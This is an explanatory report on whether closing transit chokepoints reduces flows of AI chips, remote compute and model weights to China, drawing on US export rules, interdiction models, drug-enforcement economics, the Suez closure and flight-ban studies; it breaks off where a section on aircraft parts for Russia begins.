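# Does blocking a single transit chokepoint reduce cross-border flows of AI chips and model weights?

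## How do AI chips and model weights cross borders?

A transit chokepoint is a country, port, airport or network link that much of a flow passes through on the way to its destination. Governments often try to stop a restricted good by closing such a point, for example by cancelling flights, patrolling a sea corridor or pressing a neighbouring state to stop forwarding cargo. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the debate about enforcement concerns a few places in Southeast Asia that the chips, or sometimes only their invoices, pass through. Closing one of those places might reduce the total that reaches China, or it might only move the trade to other routes. The outcome depends partly on what is moving and how it travels.

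### Chips, servers and weights

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the leading supplier is the US company Nvidia. Its H100 and H200 chips, which come up often in this subject, belong to its Hopper generation, and Nvidia has since released newer, faster generations.

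Buyers rarely use an AI chip on its own. A server is a computer that holds several chips, along with memory and networking equipment, and a data centre may link thousands of servers. A chip can therefore cross a border loose, on a circuit board or inside a finished server.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The US government defines them, in a passage cited by the law firm Cleary, as "numerical parameters" that help determine the model's output. The weights and the model's code are together enough to run the model. Unlike chips, weights are computer files, and a copy works as well as the original.

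Governments restrict chips mainly because of what large numbers of them make possible. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, has justified its controls by calling advanced chips "critical for military advantage". C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit trade, says more broadly that states want to stay ahead in developing and obtaining the most powerful chips, for both technological and geopolitical reasons. The case for restricting weights is related, because training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, and anyone who obtains the finished weights gets the result without doing the training.

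### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips, and a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) manufactures them. For the H200, the foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, as Republic World noted in *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Packaging companies then assemble and test the chips, and from there the chips take different routes.

AI chips can pass through several companies as they cross borders. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in its annual accounts for the year to January 2026, describes both direct and indirect customers. The direct customers include distributors, companies that build servers (under their own brand or for someone else), system integrators, cloud providers and AI developers. Indirect customers buy Nvidia's products through the direct ones, and include smaller cloud companies, ordinary enterprises, public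 bodies and, again, cloud providers and AI developers. Direct sales are quite concentrated, with two customers accounting for 22% and 14% of Nvidia's revenue of $215.9 billion that year. The number of possible sellers grows quickly after the first sale. A server maker can supply a distributor, the distributor can supply a data centre company in another country, and that company can install the servers, rent them out or sell them on.

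It therefore matters whether a chokepoint is in production or in transit. TSMC is a production chokepoint because if it doesn't make a chip, there is nothing to ship, and few other factories could make the chip instead. A port or a distributor's warehouse is a transit chokepoint, which chips pass through after they are made. Closing a port doesn't reduce the number of chips in the world, and their owner still has the same incentive to find another port.

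Some US rules are already upstream controls, meaning they apply where an item is made or first sold. Foundries and packagers must presume that certain advanced chips they handle are controlled data-centre chips, and they have only a limited set of ways to overcome that presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). But this rule mostly governs whose designs a foundry may make, and does much less to control finished Nvidia servers that a distributor has already bought lawfully.

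### Three flows

Servers containing AI chips travel from factories to data centres, sometimes through a third country, which is called transshipment. Customs officers can in principle inspect the servers and seize them on the way.

The second flow is remote access, which means using chips in a foreign data centre over a network, usually by renting capacity from the data centre's owner. A company in Shanghai can send its data and instructions to a data centre in Malaysia and receive the results, while the chips stay in Malaysia. For years, US export rules largely did not cover this. As the law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company renting out computing capacity was not exporting anything, because it sent the user no commodity, software or technology. A rule of November 2026 set out to change this.

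Overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to an analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research quoted in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (The Straits Times). No official count exists to check this estimate, but if it is about right, a tally of chips entering China would miss a good part of what Chinese firms can use. The use of overseas data centres also helps to explain why Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top chip importers as controls on China tightened, a rise described in *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026). Some of those chips may well have gone on to China, but buyers who could lawfully rent them where they were had less need to smuggle them.

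The third flow is model weights copied as files. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over an ordinary internet connection. Sending a copy leaves the original in place, so no stock goes missing. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a licence requirement for weights, but only for unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. The government never enforced the rule and removed the control on weights in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

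The three flows can partly substitute for one another. A firm that cannot import chips can rent them abroad, train a model there and bring home only the weights. It would still need chips somewhere to run the model.

### What the United States restricts

Under US export law, a licence requirement means that a company must get the government's permission before it ships an item. BIS will normally refuse an application reviewed under a "presumption of denial", but one reviewed "case-by-case" has a real chance. Re-export means sending imported goods on to another country. US rules also cover re-exports, including those of many chips made abroad with US technology. Diversion means delivering a controlled item to a user or country other than the authorised one. Re-export can be legal, but diversion is a breach, even if the item never crosses another border. For example, a warehouse operator in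 the right country might hand servers to the wrong customer.

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP). The measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers that it works on:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, and the second factor keeps that extra speed from counting as extra power. The main control covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they also have enough performance for their area. A matching control covers computers that contain such chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a TechCrunch calculation that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That is about 16,000 TPP per chip, more than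 three times the main threshold.

The controls on China date from October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A year later BIS tightened the limits to catch chips that companies had designed to fall just below them. From November 17, 2023 it also required a licence for sales to firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even if the firm itself operates elsewhere, and it repeated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended licensing to the whole world, but in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200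 to approved Chinese customers, and on January 15, 2026 BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. By May the government had licensed nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional data in a Romanian news report, *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. But Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Although H200 sales can still be licensed under US policy, Nvidia said on November 17, 2026 that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to October 25, as Financial Express reported in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

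US export policy has in effect created a transit chokepoint for H200 chips sold lawfully to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and only after an independent laboratory there has tested a sample of the chips. Re-exports to China from any third country still face a presumption of denial. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, a licensed chip must enter the United States, where it incurs a 25% tariff, and then go back across the Pacific. Licensed buyers use this route because it is the only lawful way to get the chip, but smugglers have no reason to use it.

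Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Singapore and Malaysia were not among the 40, so a distributor could send servers to a local buyer in either country without a licence. An offence would arise only if the servers later moved on to China or the buyer turned out to belong to a Chinese company.

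### Why Singapore appears in the records

Company accounts can greatly overstate physical trade with a hub. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, up from 8.5% the year before, as Tom's Hardware reported in *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*. The rise came as US controls were tightening, which gave reason to suspect that the extra chips were passing through Singapore to China.

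But those figures recorded where Nvidia sent the bill. A US cloud company, for instance, can receive the invoice at an office in Singapore while a factory in Taiwan ships the servers to a data centre in Ohio. Nvidia explained in a 2025 quarterly filing, quoted by Wccftech, that "Customers use Singapore to centralize invoicing while our products are almost always shipped elsewhere." In the same year, Nvidia stated that US-based customers accounted for over 99% of the data-centre computing revenue it billed to Singapore, according to Dafinchi's *NVIDIA Q2 2026*. The accounts of NVIDIA GmbH (2024), the company's German unit, also show that ownership of the products passes to customers directly from a Singapore subsidiary.

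In late 2025 Nvidia switched to sorting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. It also recalculated earlier years, so the same sales can be compared under both methods. The billing figures below come from Voronoi (2025), a data-graphics site, and the headquarters figures from Nvidia's accounts.

| Nvidia revenue, year to January 2025 | By billing address ($bn) | By customer headquarters ($bn) |
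|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | not listed separately |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| All others | 7.9 | 4.4 (includes Singapore) |

Nvidia invoiced $23.7 billion of sales to Singapore, but customers headquartered there can have bought at most $4.4 billion. China's total is higher when sales are counted by customer headquarters, because at least $7.9 billion of sales to Chinese-headquartered customers must have been invoiced to addresses outside China. That sum covers all Nvidia products, including gaming chips, and is not in itself evidence of smuggling.

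Neither column shows where the goods were shipped. Nvidia warns that shipping locations may also differ from headquarters, and it estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the following year was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Voronoi puts actual shipments to Singapore at under 2% of revenue, so the 18% does not measure transit, and closing Singapore's port would not have affected most of it. The figures still don't rule out transit through Singapore, because under 2% of revenue could be up to $2.6 billion of goods in a year, and a company's accounts don't track goods beyond the customers it knows about.

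### What counts as a reduction

Here, the effect of closing a route means the difference between the total that arrives at the destination and what would have arrived had the route stayed open. Traffic on the closed route is a poor measure of this because shipments can move to other routes. Suppose that 1,000 chips a month reach a country, 600 of them through one port. The port closes, and shipments by other routes rise from 400 to 850. Those routes have replaced 450 of the lost 600 chips, so the displacement is three quarters. The country receives 150 fewer chips a month, a reduction of 15%, even though traffic through the port has fallen by 100%.

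US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the 600,000 H200s held there have already reached China under those rules, even though mainland data centres cannot install them. Because Beijing held them up, a low count of H200s on the mainland in late 2026 would be weak evidence of whether US controls work.

The right unit of measurement also depends on the type of flow. Hardware can be measured by the number of chips or, better, by their combined total processing performance (TPP), since one new chip can do the work of several old ones. Remote access can be measured by the computing power that a country's firms can use, wherever the chips are. Adding up copies does not work for model weights. Stopping 99 of 100 server shipments would be a great success, but if one copy of a model's weights gets through, the recipient can make as many more as it likes.

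## How much should a flow fall when one route closes?

In the last example, closing a port that handled 60% of a country's chips cut arrivals by only 15%, because other routes replaced three quarters of the loss. A simple formula gives the same answer, and it also covers closures that let some traffic through:

Net reduction = s × c × (1 − D)

Closing a route reduces the whole flow by s × c × (1 − D), where s is the share of the flow that used the route before it closed, c is the fraction of that traffic that the closure stops, and D is displacement, the share of the stopped traffic that reappears on other routes. If a route carries 60% of a flow, a closure stops 90% of that traffic, and 70% of the stopped traffic reappears on other routes, the net reduction is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.162, or 16.2%.

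Displacement usually matters more than how tightly a government closes the route. In this example, a perfect closure would raise the net reduction only from 16.2% to 18%. If displacement fell from 70% to 50%, the net reduction would rise to 27%, and with no displacement it would be 54%. A government implicitly claims this last figure, s × c, when it counts all the traffic it stopped as a reduction.

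The formula takes D as given and can't predict it. Economists who model sanctions face the same difficulty. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, simulate what would happen if each pair among 80 economies stopped trading. In their model, a sanctioned link keeps a little of its trade, because no sanction blocks everything, and a fraction of the rest (the "unrecovered share") finds no other buyer or seller. This share corresponds to 1 − D, and it is an input to the model rather than a result. The model also diverts trade only to existing partners, whereas smugglers can open new routes.

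### Spare capacity on other routes

One limit on displacement is how much the other routes can carry. Suppose buyers want 100 units of a good each month, and a port can handle up to 70 units, a road 40 and an airport 30. All 100 units arrive because the three routes can carry 140 in total. If the port closes, the road and the airport can carry only 70, so arrivals fall by 30%.

After the port closes, 70 units arrive regardless of how much it carried beforehand. If it carried 70 units, the other two routes go from 30 to 70 and displacement is 57%. If it carried 50, they go from 50 to 70 and displacement is 40%. But if capacity later grows to 60 units on the road and 50 at the airport, those routes can carry everything buyers want and the fall disappears.

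| Situation | Port | Road | Airport | Units that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All routes open | 70 | 40 | 30 | 100 |
| Road closed | 70 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Port closed | 0 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Port closed, other routes expand | 0 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| All routes open, source output halved to 50 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 50 |

The maximum flow is the most that can travel from a source to a destination. A cut is any set of links whose removal would completely separate the two, and the minimum cut is the one with the smallest total capacity. By a standard theorem, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the minimum cut, so closing a route reduces the maximum flow only if it lowers that capacity. In the table, the three routes form a cut with a capacity of 140, but the minimum cut is demand, which acts like a final link with a capacity of 100. Closing the road removes 40 units of capacity, but the maximum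 flow stays at 100 because the other two routes can still carry that much.

Halving output at a single source halves the flow however many routes there are, because every route begins there. This is the basic argument for upstream controls, but it holds only if there is no other source and no large stock of goods already made. Programmes against drug crops often fail because farmers elsewhere are usually willing to take up production when it falls in one country, as Caulkins and Reuter explain in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010).

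### When the network changes in response

Researchers call choosing which links to close network interdiction. *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics* (2026) describes it as a contest between a leader and a follower. The leader has a limited budget for closing links or reducing their capacity, and the follower then sends as much as possible through what remains. A leader who knows every capacity should spend the budget where it most reduces the minimum cut, which may not be on the busiest route.

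The standard version of the problem assumes that the follower can't build new links. Kosmas, Sharkey and colleagues (2020), in *Interdicting Restructuring Networks with Applications in Illicit Trafficking*, drop that assumption and let a drug network add connections after the police act. In one of their examples, the police can remove one person from the bottom tier of the network. Under the standard calculation, the best choice is someone who can take 4 units. But removing that person prompts a dealer to form a new connection, and the total flow ends up higher than before. The police do better to remove someone who can take 7 units, because any new connections would then lead only to people who already have as much as they can take.

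By the formula, displacement in that example is above 100%, which is possible but probably unusual. It happens because dealers in the model can form certain connections only after a nearby arrest, even though those connections would have been worthwhile all along. Kosmas and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that dealers may avoid unfamiliar customers until they lose the ones they have.

The paper's more general finding is that a new link can raise the maximum flow only if it crosses the minimum cut, meaning that it gets goods past the bottleneck. Arresting people who are easy to replace therefore does little to a drug network. Closing a distributor in a transit country may do equally little if a nearby trader can take over its customers within weeks.

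### Enforcement as a tax

Routes often have no firm capacity limit, especially for small and valuable goods. Traders can usually move more by another route if they pay more for it, and the question becomes how many buyers will accept the higher price. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage change in the quantity that buyers want when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity stays constant, then:

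New quantity ÷ old quantity = (new price ÷ old price)<sup>elasticity</sup>

If the elasticity is −0.5 and a detour raises the delivered price by 20%, the new quantity is 1.2<sup>−0.5</sup> = 0.913 of the old one, a fall of about 8.7%. If the closed route had carried 60% of the flow and the closure was complete, displacement would be about 85%. The good would still be available at the higher price, but some buyers would no longer want it. With an elasticity of −2, the flow would fall by 31%.

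The public policy scholars Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman applied this reasoning to illegal drugs in a 1986 article, "Risks and Prices". Enforcement works almost like a tax, because drug dealers want to make money and so pass on the costs it imposes. If authorities regularly seize a third of all drugs, for example, traffickers will ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, and the price will cover the lost half kilogram. Dealers also want payment for the risk of prison or violence, much as deep-sea divers earn more than people who do similar work on land. According to Caulkins and Reuter, a courier company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while smuggling added about $13,500 to the price of a kilogram of cocaine.

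How much this tax reduces consumption depends on how much it raises the final price. Caulkins and Reuter consider heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram at the US border and $500,000 on the street. Suppose better interdiction raises the border price by half, to $75,000. If later dealers simply add the extra $25,000 to their prices, the street price rises by about 5%. But if their costs depend on the value of the drugs they hold (because of theft, for instance), the street price might also rise by half. With an elasticity of −0.5, consumption would fall by about 2% in the first case and 18% in the second. Price records have supported both accounts, and Caulkins and Reuter consider the question unresolved.

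The history of drug enforcement doesn't fit the theory well. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that a US cocaine seller plausibly faced more than five times the risk of prison in 2005 as in 1985, yet the price of cocaine was only a quarter as high. They still think enforcement raises prices in the long run, but that most of the effect comes from making a drug illegal and enforcing the ban moderately. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, likewise found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure increases prices, even at the level of the market that police target. The studies they reviewed were few and hard to compare, so this is weak evidence that tougher enforcement has no effect. But it suggests that governments shouldn't assume doubling enforcement will double the amount it adds to prices.

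The size of the market may matter too. If a market grows tenfold and enforcement only fivefold, the risk on each kilogram halves. Larger markets also have more connections between buyers and sellers, so removing one connection does less damage. For both reasons, Caulkins and Reuter expect enforcement to work better against a small or new trade than against an established one, although they acknowledge there is little direct evidence.

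### The closure of the Suez Canal

The closure of the Suez Canal provides a good measure of how lawful trade responds to costly rerouting. Egypt closed the canal on June 5, 1967, at the start of the Six Day War, and reopened it on June 5, 1975. Ships could still sail between Asia and Europe around southern Africa, but the voyage was longer. *Distance, Trade, and Income* (Feyrer 2009) uses the closure to estimate how trade responds to distance. The closure suits this purpose because it was a surprise (it trapped fifteen cargo ships in the canal) and because, for most countries, it was unrelated to anything else happening in their economies.

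Feyrer calculated the quickest sea voyage between the main ports of each pair of countries, with the canal and without it. He compared the change in distance with the change in trade between 1958 and 1984, across 2,605 pairs. Most pairs didn't depend on the canal, so he could use them to estimate how trade would probably have changed without the closure. He also accounted for worldwide booms and slumps and for lasting ties between countries, such as a common language. He left out the countries that fought in the war and their neighbours, along with oil exporters and landlocked countries.

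The detour affected some countries much more than others. The trade-weighted average sea distance to a country's partners rose by about 31% for India and Pakistan, 24% for Kenya and 11% for Singapore, but by only 3% for Britain and less than 1% for the United States.

Trade fell more between countries whose voyages became longer. Feyrer's main estimates put the elasticity of trade with respect to sea distance between −0.15 and −0.46, depending on which pairs and years he included. His year-by-year estimates reached about −0.5 after roughly three years. At −0.5, making a voyage 50% longer cuts trade by about 18%, and doubling its length cuts trade by 29%. At −0.15, doubling the length cuts trade by only 10%. If a pair of countries had sent all its trade through the canal, and the detour made the voyage 50% longer, the long-run estimate would imply that about 82% of that trade was displaced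 to the longer route.

The complete closure of one of the world's main shipping routes substantially reduced the affected trade, but most of it continued. The estimates cover trade between pairs of countries, and an Indian importer who bought less from Europe could have bought more from Japan. A country's total imports may therefore have fallen by less than its trade with Europe did.

Closing a route could affect smuggling more or less than it affected this trade. A detour of the same length should matter less for goods that cost very little to ship relative to their value. But smugglers risk seizure and can't book a longer route openly, unlike the owners of ships that sailed around Africa.

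### Why seizures are a poor guide

Enforcement agencies often report how much they have seized, since they can count it exactly. The amount seized is the amount shipped multiplied by the proportion caught, so it can rise because smugglers ship more or because officials catch a larger share. Suppose officials seize 100 units one year and 200 the next. If smugglers shipped 1,000 units both years, arrivals fell from 900 to 800. If they shipped 1,000 and then 2,000, arrivals doubled from 900 to 1,800. A year without seizures is just as ambiguous, because smugglers may have given up or found a route that nobody watches.

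Smugglers also take fewer precautions when their goods become cheaper to replace, as Reuter, Crawford and Cave (1988) point out in *Sealing the Borders*, a RAND study for the US Defense Department. Seizures can then rise even if enforcement hasn't improved. Between 1981 and 1985, US seizures of cocaine at sea, in the air and at the border rose from 1.7 to 25 tonnes a year. A shortage would normally have pushed up the wholesale price, but it fell from $60,000 to $40,000 a kilogram.

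Reuter and colleagues also built a simulation in which smugglers choose among eleven routes, learn from past losses and shift towards cheaper and safer routes. In the baseline case, 127.75 tonnes of cocaine arrive in a year and the authorities seize 32.5 tonnes. When the authorities raise the chance of catching a shipment on one air route from 20% to 50%, seizures rise by 2.5% but arrivals fall by only 0.6%. If that route had carried a tenth of the cocaine, and smugglers had neither changed routes nor replaced their losses, arrivals would have fallen by nearly 4%.

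Closing more routes has a larger effect, but judging by seizures would still overstate it. With a 50% chance of capture on five routes that change unpredictably, seizures rise by 53% and arrivals fall by 15%. With the same risk on ten of the eleven routes, seizures rise by 79% and arrivals fall by 25%, partly because smugglers use the remaining route, an expensive land crossing, more. Many of the inputs were educated guesses, so these numbers aren't forecasts. But where Reuter and colleagues lacked data, they generally chose assumptions that would make interdiction look effective, including a demand elasticity of −2. If buyers were less responsive to price, arrivals would have fallen by less.

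### What a good test needs

A convincing study of a closure has to measure the total that arrives by all routes. This is difficult when traders hide what they are doing, but trade statistics sometimes reveal it. Barbaglia, Croux and Wilms (2022), in *Detecting Anti-dumping Circumvention*, looked for goods that reached the European Union through third countries to avoid anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices. For each product, they added up the trade from the targeted country to every possible intermediary and from there to the EU, so they didn't have to guess which intermediary traders would use. They tracked this total before, during and after the duty.

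The method correctly identified 86% of the trade flows that EU authorities had investigated for this kind of evasion. But the sample had only 18 products, and the authorities had investigated all but four of them, so the study provides little evidence about how often the method would raise a false alarm. Trade statistics also can't show that the goods entering an intermediary are the same ones that leave it.

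Even a perfect count of arrivals can't show a closure's effect without an estimate of what would have arrived otherwise. Suppose that arrivals rise from 1,000 to 1,100 units after a closure, but grow by 40% in similar countries that the closure didn't affect. Without the closure, about 1,400 units would probably have arrived, so the net reduction is about 21% even though the total went up. This matters for goods such as AI chips, for which demand has grown quickly. The diverted traffic must also not pass through the comparison countries. If a researcher compares a closed port with a neighboring port that has taken over its traffic, they will overestimate the closure's effect.

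Prices help explain why a quantity changed. If a closure has made a good scarcer, its price should rise at the destination relative to its price elsewhere. If arrivals and the price fall together, demand has probably fallen. Prices can also stand in for quantities that nobody can count reliably, which is why Reuter and colleagues judged interdiction mainly by the gap between a drug's price on leaving the source country and its price on arrival in the United States.

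The answer can depend on when the effect is measured. With the values of s and c used earlier, displacement of 20% in the first month would mean a net reduction of 43%. If displacement reached 90% a year later, the net reduction would be 5%, so an early study would greatly overstate the lasting effect. An early study could also understate the effect, as at Suez, where the loss of trade took about three years to reach its full size. Drug dealers may respond slowly as well, since they seldom lose enough money to be forced out of business and may take a long time to notice that their risks have risen. Measuring the effect at several dates is therefore best, although later estimates will be less certain because more other things will have changed.

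## What did flight bans do to the flows they targeted?

Governments have banned flights to stop migrants from reaching a border and to keep diseases out, and since 2022 Western countries have tried to wear down Russia's airlines by cutting off aircraft and parts. The results varied widely, depending mainly on what was moving and how easily it could take another route.

| | Migrants flying to Belarus | Infectious diseases | Aircraft parts for Russia |
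|---|---|---|---|
| Target | People heading for the EU through Minsk | Infected travellers | Spares for Airbus and Boeing aircraft |
| Closure | Turkey and several airlines refused some nationalities | China closed off Wuhan; airlines cut flights to West Africa and China | Western governments banned sales |
| Alternatives | Few at first, later Russia | Other infected cities | Dealers in countries without sanctions |
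| Result | Crossing attempts fell by about 90%, partly for other reasons | Cases arrived later | Parts still arrived, at higher prices |
| Duration | Partial recovery within two years | Usually days or weeks | Damage still growing after four years |

### Flights to Minsk

In the summer of 2021 the government of Belarus began helping migrants, mostly from the Middle East, reach its borders with Poland, Lithuania and Latvia. It relaxed its visa rules, and travel agencies sold "tours" to people who wanted to enter the European Union. The migrants flew to Minsk, the capital, and travelled to the border by road.

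Iraq suspended its direct flights to Minsk in August under EU pressure, but Iraqis could still fly through other cities, such as Istanbul and Damascus. In mid-November, Turkey stopped Iraqi, Syrian and Yemeni citizens from flying to Minsk from its airports, and within days the Belarusian airline Belavia and the Syrian airline Cham Wings had also restricted their flights.

The figures below for Poland come from the Polish government's *Political crisis initiated by the regime of Alexander Lukashenka* (2021). The figures for Germany, where most of the migrants were heading, come from Republic World.

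| 2021 | Attempts to cross from Belarus into Poland | Unauthorised entries into Germany linked to Belarus |
|---|---|---|
| August | 3,500 | 474 |
| September | 7,700 | 2,049 |
| October | 17,400 | 5,294 |
| November | 8,900 | 2,849 |
| December | 1,500 (to the 27th) | 521 (to the 29th) |

Attempts rose fivefold in the two months after Iraq suspended its flights, so closing that one route didn't stop the flow. After the wider closure, the Polish and German counts both fell to about a tenth of their October level. The German count is the better measure of arrivals, because Polish guards may have counted the same person several times.

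Polish border measures probably explain only part of the fall. Poland imposed a state of emergency along the border on September 2, yet attempts to cross more than doubled the next month. For every 100 attempts at the Polish border, there were about 30 entries into Germany in October, 32 in November and 35 in December. That ratio should have fallen if guards had become much better at stopping people. The comparison is rough, because people took time to reach Germany and the growing number of Polish troops may have discouraged some from trying. But it suggests that the fall came mainly from fewer people trying to cross.

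The effect of repatriation is harder to separate from that of the flight restrictions. Iraq flew home some 4,000 of its citizens stranded in Belarus, according to Arab News' *Poland: some 600 migrant crossings into EU foiled this year*. If each had tried to cross once every ten days, that would be 12,000 attempts a month, or most of the drop in attempts between October and December. Belarus also cleared the main camps near the border in November, and the weather got colder.

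The flight restrictions stopped new arrivals but did not remove the people already in Belarus. The repatriation flights took those people home, but would have achieved little if others had kept landing in Minsk. Daily crossing attempts fell gradually, which fits this account. Polish guards recorded 346 on a Sunday soon after the camps closed, according to TVN24's *Border Guard: 150 migrants tried to force their way into Poland*, and 26 on December 20, according to Notes from Poland.

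The flow later recovered in part. There were about 26,000 attempts to cross the border illegally in 2023, nearly 10,000 more than in 2022, according to Statista's *Poland: attempts of illegal crossing of the Polish-Belarusian border*. The 2,500 attempts in December 2023 exceeded the total for December 2021. Polish officials have said that many of the later migrants held Russian visas and reached Belarus through Russia, which has few checks on its border with Belarus. The annual totals don't show how people reached Belarus, so we can't tell from them how much of the traffic through Russia had shifted from earlier routes and how much was new. Attempts in 2023 averaged about 2,200 a month, far below the October 2021 peak but far above the 120 that Poland recorded in all of 2020.

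### Infected travellers

On January 23, 2020, China stopped travel in and out of Wuhan, the city where COVID-19 first spread. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) used a simulation to estimate the effect in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*. Their model divides the world into more than 3,200 areas, most of them centred on an airport, and moves simulated people between them using data on flights and ground travel. Each simulated person is susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, or "removed" (no longer able to infect anyone).

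The researchers ran the model with many transmission rates and kept those that best matched the cases other countries had found in travellers from China. On average, each infected person infected about 2.6 others, and the number of infections doubled every 4.2 days. They then compared simulations with and without the Wuhan ban.

The ban delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only about three days, because infected people had already reached many other cities. By January 31 it had reduced infections outside Wuhan by about 10%.

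The effect on other countries was larger at first. About 86% of the cases that China exported before the ban had come from Wuhan, so stopping all of those, with nothing replacing them, would have cut exports by about 86%. In the model, exports fell by 77% in early February, which implies displacement of roughly 10%. But they began growing again within two to three weeks, now led by Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen. The outbreaks in those cities were growing by themselves, so exports could rise without travellers from Wuhan finding another route.

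Chinazzi and colleagues also simulated wider cuts in travel to and from mainland China. Even a 90% cut delayed the epidemic there by no more than two weeks unless people also reduced transmission. By March 1, other countries would still have been detecting 35 imported cases a day with a 90% cut, and 170 a day with a 40% cut. If transmission also fell by a quarter, these figures dropped to 5 and 26.

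A short calculation shows why such a large cut gains so little time. If infections double at a steady rate, the time before exported cases return to their old level is:

Delay = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ share of travel that remains)

If cases double every 4.2 days, a 40% cut in travel delays spread by about 3 days, a 90% cut by 14 days and a 99% cut by 28 days. Stopping nine-tenths of the remaining travellers adds only two weeks each time. The review *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza* reports similar results from a model of the 2009 influenza pandemic. In that model, a 40% cut in air travel delayed spread to other countries by less than three days and a 90% cut by less than two weeks, while restrictions that began more than six weeks after the first alert had no effect.

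Flight bans delay a disease for longer when it spreads more slowly. In *Assessing the International Spreading Risk Associated with the 2014 West African Ebola Outbreak*, Gomes, Pastore y Piontti and colleagues (2014) simulated an 80% cut in air traffic to and from West Africa. In the simulation, cases reached other countries about three to four weeks later. Flights into Liberia did fall by a similar share, from 27 a week to 6, according to *Ebola: is the response justified?* The same article notes that the restrictions also held up medical supplies and health workers, who were needed to end the epidemic at its source.

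Because a virus multiplies after it arrives, a flight ban can delay cases without preventing them. Suppose a ban reduces the number of infected arrivals from 100 to 10. If each infected person infects more than one other, the 10 cases will probably still grow to 100, and the ban only delays the outbreak by the time that growth takes. But if each person infects only 0.5 others on average, each arrival leads to about two cases in total, including the traveller. The ban then prevents most cases, reducing the eventual total from about 200 to 20.

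*Eliminating COVID-19* (2020) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model. Travel restrictions alone only delay an outbreak, but combined with strong local measures they can sometimes determine whether it dies out. A delay can also help if hospitals or governments use it to prepare.

Exemptions weaken a ban further. *Should international borders re-open?* (2021) estimates that Australia's ban on foreign travellers from Italy cut COVID-19 cases imported from there by 78%. Its ban on travellers from Iran had a smaller effect, apparently because most people arriving from Iran were Australian citizens or residents, whom the ban exempted.

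All of these estimates depend on models, since nobody can observe the same epidemic without the restrictions. The models all assume that infections grow exponentially, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear. Chinazzi and colleagues checked their results against reported cases in Chinese provinces and found a fairly strong correlation (0.74), although they estimated that China was detecting only about one infection in four.

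Like a virus, model weights can multiply after they arrive. Chips can't, so aircraft parts are the more useful comparison for hardware.

### Aircraft parts for Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western governments banned the sale of aircraft parts to Russian airlines, and Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying them in March 2022. Russian airlines had hundreds of Western aircraft, many of which belonged to foreign leasing companies that couldn't get them back. The sanctions were supposed to ground these aircraft gradually as parts wore out.

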